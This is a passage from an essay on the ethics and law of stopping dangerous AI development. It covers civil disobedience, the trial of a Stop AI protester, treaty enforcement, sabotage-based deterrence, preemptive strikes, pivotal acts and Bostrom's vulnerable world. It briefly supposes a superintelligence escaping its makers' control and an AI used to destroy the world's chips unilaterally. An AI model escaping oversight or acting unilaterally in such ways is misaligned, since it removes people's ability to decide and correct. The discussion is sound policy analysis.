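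In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. People who engage in it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole. He thought it was justified in a nearly just society under three conditions. The injustice must be substantial and clear, such as a serious violation of equal basic liberties. Normal political appeals must have failed, except in extreme cases. If many groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they should limit their protests so that together they don't destroy respect for the law.

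Protest against AI fits Rawls's definition of civil disobedience better than it meets his conditions for justifying it. Rawls wanted the injustice to be clear because protesters appeal to a sense of justice that they share with the majority. He was wary of disobedience over economic policy, where the facts are complicated and people can't easily check who is right. The chance of extinction from AI is at least as hard to check. Protesters have a stronger case when they object to the lack of any public decision. People can see, without settling the forecasts, that a few companies are taking a risk that their own executives describe as serious and that the public never voted on.

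Candice Delmas defends a wider range of disobedience in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that the usual grounds for a duty to obey the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also create a duty to break the law when it protects an injustice. She thinks *uncivil* disobedience, which may be secret, evasive or offensive, is sometimes justified too. Delmas is right that it would have been absurd to expect people who helped slaves escape in the United States to announce their plans and accept arrest, as Rawls's conditions require.

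It is less clear how much Delmas's argument permits here. The duty to help people in danger is relevant if AI threatens everyone, but it doesn't improve a protester's evidence for that threat or justify ineffective action. Secrecy is also a problem when the facts are in dispute, because others can't question someone who stays hidden. An employee who leaks a suppressed safety report acts uncivilly in Delmas's sense, and may break the law, but she informs the public and lets them decide what to do, whereas a saboteur decides for them. The case for the leaker is therefore much stronger, even if both are equally frightened and sincere.

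### The blockade of OpenAI's entrance

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained shut the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The group wants a permanent international ban on AI development and says it uses only non-violent methods. Police told the protesters they were on private property and could continue on a public pavement a few feet away. When they refused to move, officers cut the chains and cited the protesters. The blockade probably held up little work because it was a Saturday.

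One of the protesters was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, whom the District Attorney charged with four misdemeanours. She became the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), her lawyer planned to use the *necessity defence*, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Her side had also issued a subpoena for Altman, hoping that his evidence would help to establish the danger, but the court quashed it before the trial. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant who claims necessity has to show that each of these was more likely true than not:

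1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act didn't create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

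Stuart Russell testified for the defence as an expert on AI risk. Such testimony can help a jury see that fear of the technology is reasonable, and there was little doubt that Kaufmyn was sincere. The other elements of her defence were harder to establish. Even a juror who accepted Russell's views on AI might doubt that there was an emergency that Saturday, or that one locked door could prevent extinction. Kaufmyn could also have protested legally on the pavement. She might fairly reply that this wouldn't have stopped OpenAI either, but that only shows that neither course was likely to avert the danger.

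Courts have been sceptical of such defences before. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), people had disrupted a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador. A federal appeals court ruled that necessity can never excuse *indirect* civil disobedience, in which people break a law they don't object to in order to protest against something else. One reason it gave was that protesters can always petition Congress. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts. Juries elsewhere have sometimes been more sympathetic. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a coal power station's chimney. They argued, with the climate scientist James Hansen as a witness, that they were protecting property from climate change. Their defence relied on a statute about protecting property, so the case isn't a close precedent for a trespass in San Francisco.

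In June 2026, the jury found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports the protesters, said the jury had rejected the necessity defence, according to NDTV. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict isn't evidence that the jurors thought AI was safe.

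The judge later dismissed the count of interfering with a business, "because of first amendment issues", according to Kaufmyn's lawyer. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail on the remaining counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that credit for good time would reduce this to seven days. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer planned to challenge the stay-away order. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn, aged 69, began her sentence on 14 August and said she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm".

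One can accept the verdict and still think she acted well. Kaufmyn protested openly, hurt nobody and said beforehand that she would accept the consequences, as Rawls asked of people who break the law for a cause. It is more doubtful that ordinary political appeals had failed by February 2025, or that the injustice was clear enough to meet his standard. A court can convict someone like her and still be lenient, and seven days is much less than the year she could have faced. The chained door was more serious than it may sound if anyone inside might have needed to get out quickly.

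At a press conference before the trial, Krueger said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take direct, non-violent action. His advice is better than the comparison, which taken literally would permit violence, since a person with a gun to his head may use force. Kaufmyn has begun to shift her focus from the companies to the politicians at San Francisco's City Hall, who she said are "the ones that need to stop those companies."

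## Enforcement by states and across borders

Kaufmyn now appeals to politicians, who can use the government to outlaw a dangerous project and send police to close the plant, which goes further than chaining a door shut. On the island, the council's officers and a lone saboteur might cut the same cable on the same evidence, so it isn't obvious why the officers' act should be any better. Locke's answer was that people without a government lack a settled law that everyone knows, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out the judge's decision.

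Suppose the council first makes a rule that nobody may run a project with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The rule also covers the company's rivals and the council's own power station, so the council can't easily use it to punish a firm it dislikes. At a hearing, the company's engineers can challenge the 1% estimate, the council's experts have to defend it, and the company can appeal if it loses. If a court later finds that the machine was safe, the company can claim compensation and voters can remove the councillors. The saboteur, by contrast, made up her own rule and nobody has questioned her evidence. If she is wrong, the company can at best sue her, and she could never pay for the plant.

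A council may still ban a harmless machine out of fear or approve a deadly one for a bribe. But officials who have to publish a rule and defend it in court are more likely to discover an error than someone who answers to nobody. A judge can also close a plant immediately and hear the full evidence later.

A state loses most of these advantages when it acts outside its own borders. The world has no legislature, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. A state that bombs a foreign laboratory usually chooses the rule it enforces, weighs the evidence in secret and judges its own conduct afterwards. Its position relative to the people living near the laboratory is much like the saboteur's, although it has more military power.

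### From liability to force

Governments have many options short of bombing. The table lists them roughly in order of how strongly they coerce.

| Means | What the enforcer does | What it should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Makes a developer pay for harm after it happens | That the developer caused the harm and, unless liability is strict, was at fault |
| Licensing | Forbids the work until a regulator approves it | That this type of work is dangerous, and that the regulator has authority over the developer |
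| Export controls | Stops its own firms from selling chips or equipment to some buyers | A reasonable fear of misuse, without proof against each buyer |
| Sanctions | Cuts off trade or freezes assets until a state changes course | Good evidence of a serious danger or breach, and a fair chance of success without ruining bystanders |
| Sabotage | Damages a particular project, usually in secret | Strong evidence about that project, and no milder means that would work |
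| Military attack | Destroys the project and probably kills people | All of this, plus evidence that the harm is grave and that waiting would make it much harder to prevent |

Export controls are easier to justify than their position in the table suggests, because a country that refuses to sell chips usually takes nothing the buyer already owns. They are also unusually powerful in AI. According to the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A few governments could therefore deny most of the world the hardware for advanced AI without crossing anyone's border.

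Sanctions are harder to justify because the people who suffer seldom made the decision. UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s caused widespread hardship, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Secretly breaking one machine might have hurt far fewer people, so an enforcer can't assume that non-violent measures do less harm.

Sabotage is hard to classify in law. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most cyber operations probably don't amount to a use of force, so a state wouldn't have to justify them as self-defence, although other rules of international law still apply. Many people think that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, but no state has said so. States that use cyber weapons themselves have little reason to ask for a clear rule.

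### A ban backed by force

Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

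Readers discussing extracts from the article on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how radical the plan was. One thought it went far beyond enforcing a treaty, since it threatened countries that had never signed. Another replied that a state that refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly ignored it could also expect retaliation. A third, who was afraid of bombing China, thought the plan made sense if disaster was more than 99% likely without it, as Yudkowsky believes, but was "absolutely insane" if the figure was below 20%. But a 20% chance of extinction is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so the probability alone can't make the plan insane. Whether it is also depends on whether bombing would remove the danger and how likely it would be to start a war.

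Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the proposal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because a superintelligence would kill them too. They imagine a holdout leader who thinks AI has a 95% chance of making its creator rich and powerful and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They hope that clear warnings from the great powers would stop him. If warnings failed, they would accept limited military action, or war if he escalated.

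This leader may be wrong, but he isn't obviously confused. Scher cited a median estimate among AI researchers of about 10%, which is much closer to the leader's figure than to Yudkowsky's. A better objection is that, even by his own estimate, he would be imposing a 5% chance of death on eight billion people for his country's benefit. That objection doesn't depend on doom being certain, but it supports pressing him to stop more clearly than it supports killing the people who work for him. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a similar gap in the book, which argues much less fully for the treaty, and for adopting it now, than for the danger itself.

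*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI, sets out a detailed draft agreement. States would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored building.

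The draft also restricts research, although Scher and colleagues admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. If that continued, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller machines, eventually including home computers. The research restrictions are meant to avoid this, but governments would have to monitor scientists instead.

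The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that decides unanimously. An accused state would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The agreement would allow cyber or military attacks only in an emergency or after other means had failed. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and end the attack once the project stopped. The Council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

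These conditions provide some of what the saboteur lacks, including a general rule and a duty to give reasons. Their weak point is who judges the attack. The review comes after the bombing, and if the Council also conducts reviews by unanimity, the United States could block a finding against an American attack. The two governments also represent only about a fifth of the world's people. A court with judges from countries that have no AI industry would be slower, but much easier for everyone else to trust.

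Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. The comparison is reasonable if a superintelligence would obey its makers, which MIRI doubts. But the surveillance would start as soon as the agreement did, so its safeguards would have to be ready by then.

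### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. They don't think states will wait for a treaty. They expect a government that sees a rival about to gain total military superiority to sabotage the rival's project, first by covert or cyber means and perhaps eventually with missiles. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

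Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, which everybody can recognise. For AI, Hendrycks suggests using *intelligence recursion* as the trigger, meaning the point at which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this would leave very little time to respond. An earlier trigger is also hard to define, since a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably gets better at AI research too, and even its developers can't predict by how much. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses at length the further difficulty that foreign spies know less than the developers do.

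Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which is enough time to interfere. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how devastating, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. This is a fair point about deliberate acts such as attacking a power grid. But a company might start a recursion by accident, or its government might not notice, and a vague threat can't deter someone who doesn't realise that it applies to them.

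A second doubt is whether sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI points out that developers can restore the last clean copy of a damaged model, and that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes that deterrence may slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly accept this. They hope to give states some years to set up inspections, so the value of the delay depends on whether states do so.

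In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage gives a determined state any reason to stop. A state that stops voluntarily loses its project. A state that continues also loses it if the sabotage works, but may win everything if the sabotage fails. So if only the project is threatened, racing can still be the better bet. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against attack is expensive and slows it down, and that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and face something worse. MIRI worries about that escalation because it may involve an attack on targets that have nothing to do with AI. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles will be the only way left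 to stop them.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race, and that MAIM would reduce them by getting states to discuss triggers and allow inspections. History gives their prediction some support. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers afraid of being subjugated have sometimes started preventive wars. Still, a doctrine that justifies such an attack may make one more likely. Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), avoids this problem by making the United States more resilient without trying to restrict the pace of AI. That might help a country survive a hostile rival's AI, but it would do little for anyone if a superintelligence escaped its makers' control.

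### Striking before an attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Read strictly, it forbids a state from striking first, but states have increasingly claimed a right to act against an imminent attack, as ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law* explains.

The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the boat, which was carrying supplies to Canadian rebels, and one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the principle but insisted that the raid had met it.

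Lawyers distinguish *anticipatory* self-defence, against an attack that is about to happen, from *preventive* self-defence, against a danger that may develop later. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a state acting in anticipation must be virtually certain who will attack, where and when, while a state acting preventively need not be. The same work finds that many states and scholars are comfortable with anticipatory self-defence. The United States adopted a preventive doctrine after the attacks of September 2001, but its legality was contested, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*.

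Michael Walzer thought the *Caroline* test too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed a state to strike first when an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the danger. He defended Israel's first strike in 1967 on these grounds. But he rejected preventive war against a state that is merely growing more powerful, because a state can gain power without planning to attack, and because killing people over a distant possibility treats them as enemies before they are enemies.

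Walzer's conditions suit a government that is building a superintelligence to conquer its rivals, but not a careless developer who intends no injury and may sincerely hope to cure diseases. The law of self-defence has the same difficulty because it assumes an attacker, and a laboratory whose machine kills everyone by accident has not carried out an armed attack. Article XII of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website nevertheless relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the ground that the speed of the threat may require states to act in advance. A *Caroline*-style test might permit this if a superintelligence were hours from completion, but would hardly permit it against a data centre whose model might become dangerous after another two years of work.

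A closer precedent involved no attacker. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker, ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil. After other methods failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the case as an example of *necessity*, which can excuse breaking a rule when nothing else will protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But the crew had left the ship, and nobody was going to fight to defend it. The Commission also ruled out necessity as an excuse for breaking the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression, so necessity would probably not excuse an air raid on an occupied laboratory in another country.

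#### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that hadn't yet started up. Israel believed that Iraq meant to use it to make nuclear weapons, and claimed self-defence. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

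The reactor never operated, but Iraq went on to seek a bomb in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the attack had set off a covert weapons programme that hadn't previously existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, but defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it. Defenders of the strike can answer that Saddam Hussein might have built a bomb sooner with the reactor.

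Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 is a better example for supporters of force. Syria didn't retaliate or rebuild, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

#### Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme and other targets on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". The Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iranian authorities counted more than 1,000 dead in twelve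 days of fighting, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. The strike shows that powerful states will use force to stop a technology they fear, but the missing uranium shows that an attacker can destroy a building without destroying what matters most inside it. A trained AI model is even easier to move, since its owner can copy it to another country before a strike. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop a dangerous system before anyone trains it, because afterwards they would have to control every machine that could run it.

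Civilians also depend on data centres far more than they did on Osirak. After attacks on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, some banks there reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). A strike meant to destroy one company's AI project might also cut off a hospital's records.

An attacker may also be wrong about the target. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it no longer had. Such mistakes are more likely when real threats are rare. Suppose spies examine 50 suspicious data centres, one of which hides a superintelligence project. If they recognise a real project 90% of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless one 5% of the time, they can expect 0.9 correct accusations and 2.45 false ones, so about 73% of the sites they accuse will be harmless. That error rate might be tolerable when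 the next step is an inspection, which is a good reason to require one before any airstrike.

### States that never joined

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. Without this rule, any two countries could legislate for a third. The draft treaty on the book's website would nonetheless let its parties use force against non-parties, and the parties would agree that such attacks aren't aggression. That agreement would bind only the parties, not the state under attack, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

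The parties have a better argument that doesn't depend on the treaty. A state that hasn't signed the treaty still has a duty not to kill people in neighbouring states, just as Canada had a duty not to let a smelter's fumes damage American farms. If a non-party's project threatens everyone, the parties can object to that danger, but this doesn't give them a right to enforce the treaty's details. A non-party that trains a harmless medical model with twice the permitted 10^24 operations breaks the parties' rule but doesn't wrong them, and bombing it for that would be indefensible.

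Both MIRI's draft and an earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Nearly every state is a member of that treaty, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. These four have faced export restrictions, sanctions or diplomatic pressure to very different degrees, but nobody has bombed their weapons programmes to enforce the treaty. Other states did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, which were all members.

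Force has been used against states that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, whether or not they had signed the treaty. A reader of Yudkowsky's article made a similar observation about the Israeli strikes, and added that nobody suggests bombing Russia. This is a problem for an AI treaty that relies on force, because the countries best able to build a superintelligence, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Force might stop a small country from racing, but enforcement between those two would have to depend mainly on inspections and on each wanting the other to keep to the deal.

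Enforcement should be easier for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect. A speaker presenting the MIRI draft argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a nuclear weapon threatens mainly its owner's enemies, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its builder as well. A state that believes this has its own reason to comply. That reason doesn't apply to a state that thinks it can keep control, which is the state the others would worry about.

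The nuclear treaty also offered states that gave up the bomb a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology, along with a promise from the existing nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, which they have kept poorly. Scher and colleagues suggest offering new members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The website's draft would deny non-members chips that could lead to superintelligence. Nozick's principle of compensation supports a generous offer. If rich countries forbid a poor one to develop a technology that might have enriched it, they should share enough of the safe benefits, such as new medicines, to make up for the disadvantage.

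### The enforcer's own risks

In their commentary on MAIM, Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the unilateral and coercive act is the bid for total dominance. That description fits a state that really is planning conquest, but a rival often has to guess at the plan from the size of a data centre.

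Even if a state guesses correctly, attacking a laboratory on its own judgement also raises the chance that other people will die, and the state hasn't asked for their consent either. One might call this the *symmetry objection*. If it is wrong for a developer to gamble with the lives of people in Kenya or Peru, anyone defending the attack needs to explain why a government may do the same to stop the developer.

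Whether an attack on a foreign project would save lives on balance can depend on how dangerous the project is. Suppose the project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and bombing it would remove a tenth of that risk. The attack would prevent eight million expected deaths. If it also had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, it would cause ten million expected deaths, more than it prevents. If the project's risk were 10% instead, the same attack would prevent 80 million. Two governments with the same arsenal and values could reach opposite conclusions because they trust different forecasters. The unilateralist's curse applies to governments considering such attacks as it does to developers.

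Supporters of enforcement can reply that preventing a risk is morally different from creating one, because the developer chose to endanger everyone and the enforcer is only responding. This is a good answer to the developer, who can hardly complain about risks he faces because of his own reckless project. It is less convincing for a family living downwind of the data centre, who had nothing to do with the project and would face a new danger from the bombs.

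The reply works for bystanders only when enforcement makes them safer too. A speeding fire engine endangers pedestrians, but each of them is better off living in a town with a fast fire brigade. If an attack lowered the family's chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, counting the risks from both the machine and the war, they would have much less to complain about. If it lowered the risk for the attacker's citizens but raised it for the family, the attacker, like the developer, would be benefiting itself by endangering them. If the attack would help everyone, the attacker should be able to persuade at least some of the other governments whose people it claims to protect.

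#### Pivotal acts

Enforcement by a single laboratory is the extreme case. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a *pivotal act*, in which the first group to build a powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The group would be enforcing a rule that no legislature had passed, using a machine that only the group believed to be safe. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that destroys all the world's advanced graphics chips, which he offered as a stand-in for a real plan.

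Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticised the idea in an essay the same year. He argued that a laboratory with this plan would frighten other laboratories and governments into racing against it or resisting it, and would damage trust among its own staff. He also thought that the world's need to stop dangerous projects does not justify one group stopping them alone. He argued that it matters who stops them, so a laboratory that has discovered a danger should make the evidence available to regulators with broader support.

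Critch's objection is strongest while there is time for regulators to listen. A defender of pivotal acts will say that governments may ignore the evidence, and that a second laboratory may finish an uncontrollable system next week. In that emergency, the first laboratory might briefly have authority like that of Estlund's flight attendant after the crash. But a laboratory that has planned its pivotal act for years can't claim that the emergency surprised it, because it had time to ask for authority and chose instead to build the means to act without it.

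#### The vulnerable world

Bostrom has made the best-known case for much stronger enforcement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, or beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, he imagines that physicists had learned to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If only one adult in a million used it, there would be about 6,000 attackers, and no city would be safe for long.

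Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no global institution can make states cooperate. The remedy would be far more effective policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone, and effective global government. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that these powers could support a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

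If we could discover a technology that by default destroys civilization (Bostrom's "black ball"), waiting for unanimous consent before enforcing anything would be fatal, and the symmetry objection can't require it. People in a world where nuclear bombs could be made with a battery and other common materials could reasonably accept searches that would be outrageous in ours. But Bostrom's argument supports institutions that can govern everyone, including the strongest state. It does little to justify that state policing the others on its own authority. The surveillance needed for enforcement would also subject everyone to domination by whoever ran it.

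For now, the development of superintelligence is easier to police than the battery-powered bomb, because building the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialised chips from a few factories. Governments can watch a few hundred large buildings and leave people's homes alone. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, that will become harder every year. They argue that governments should therefore act soon. This is a good argument even for someone who dislikes their treaty, because the later governments begin, the more people they will have to watch.
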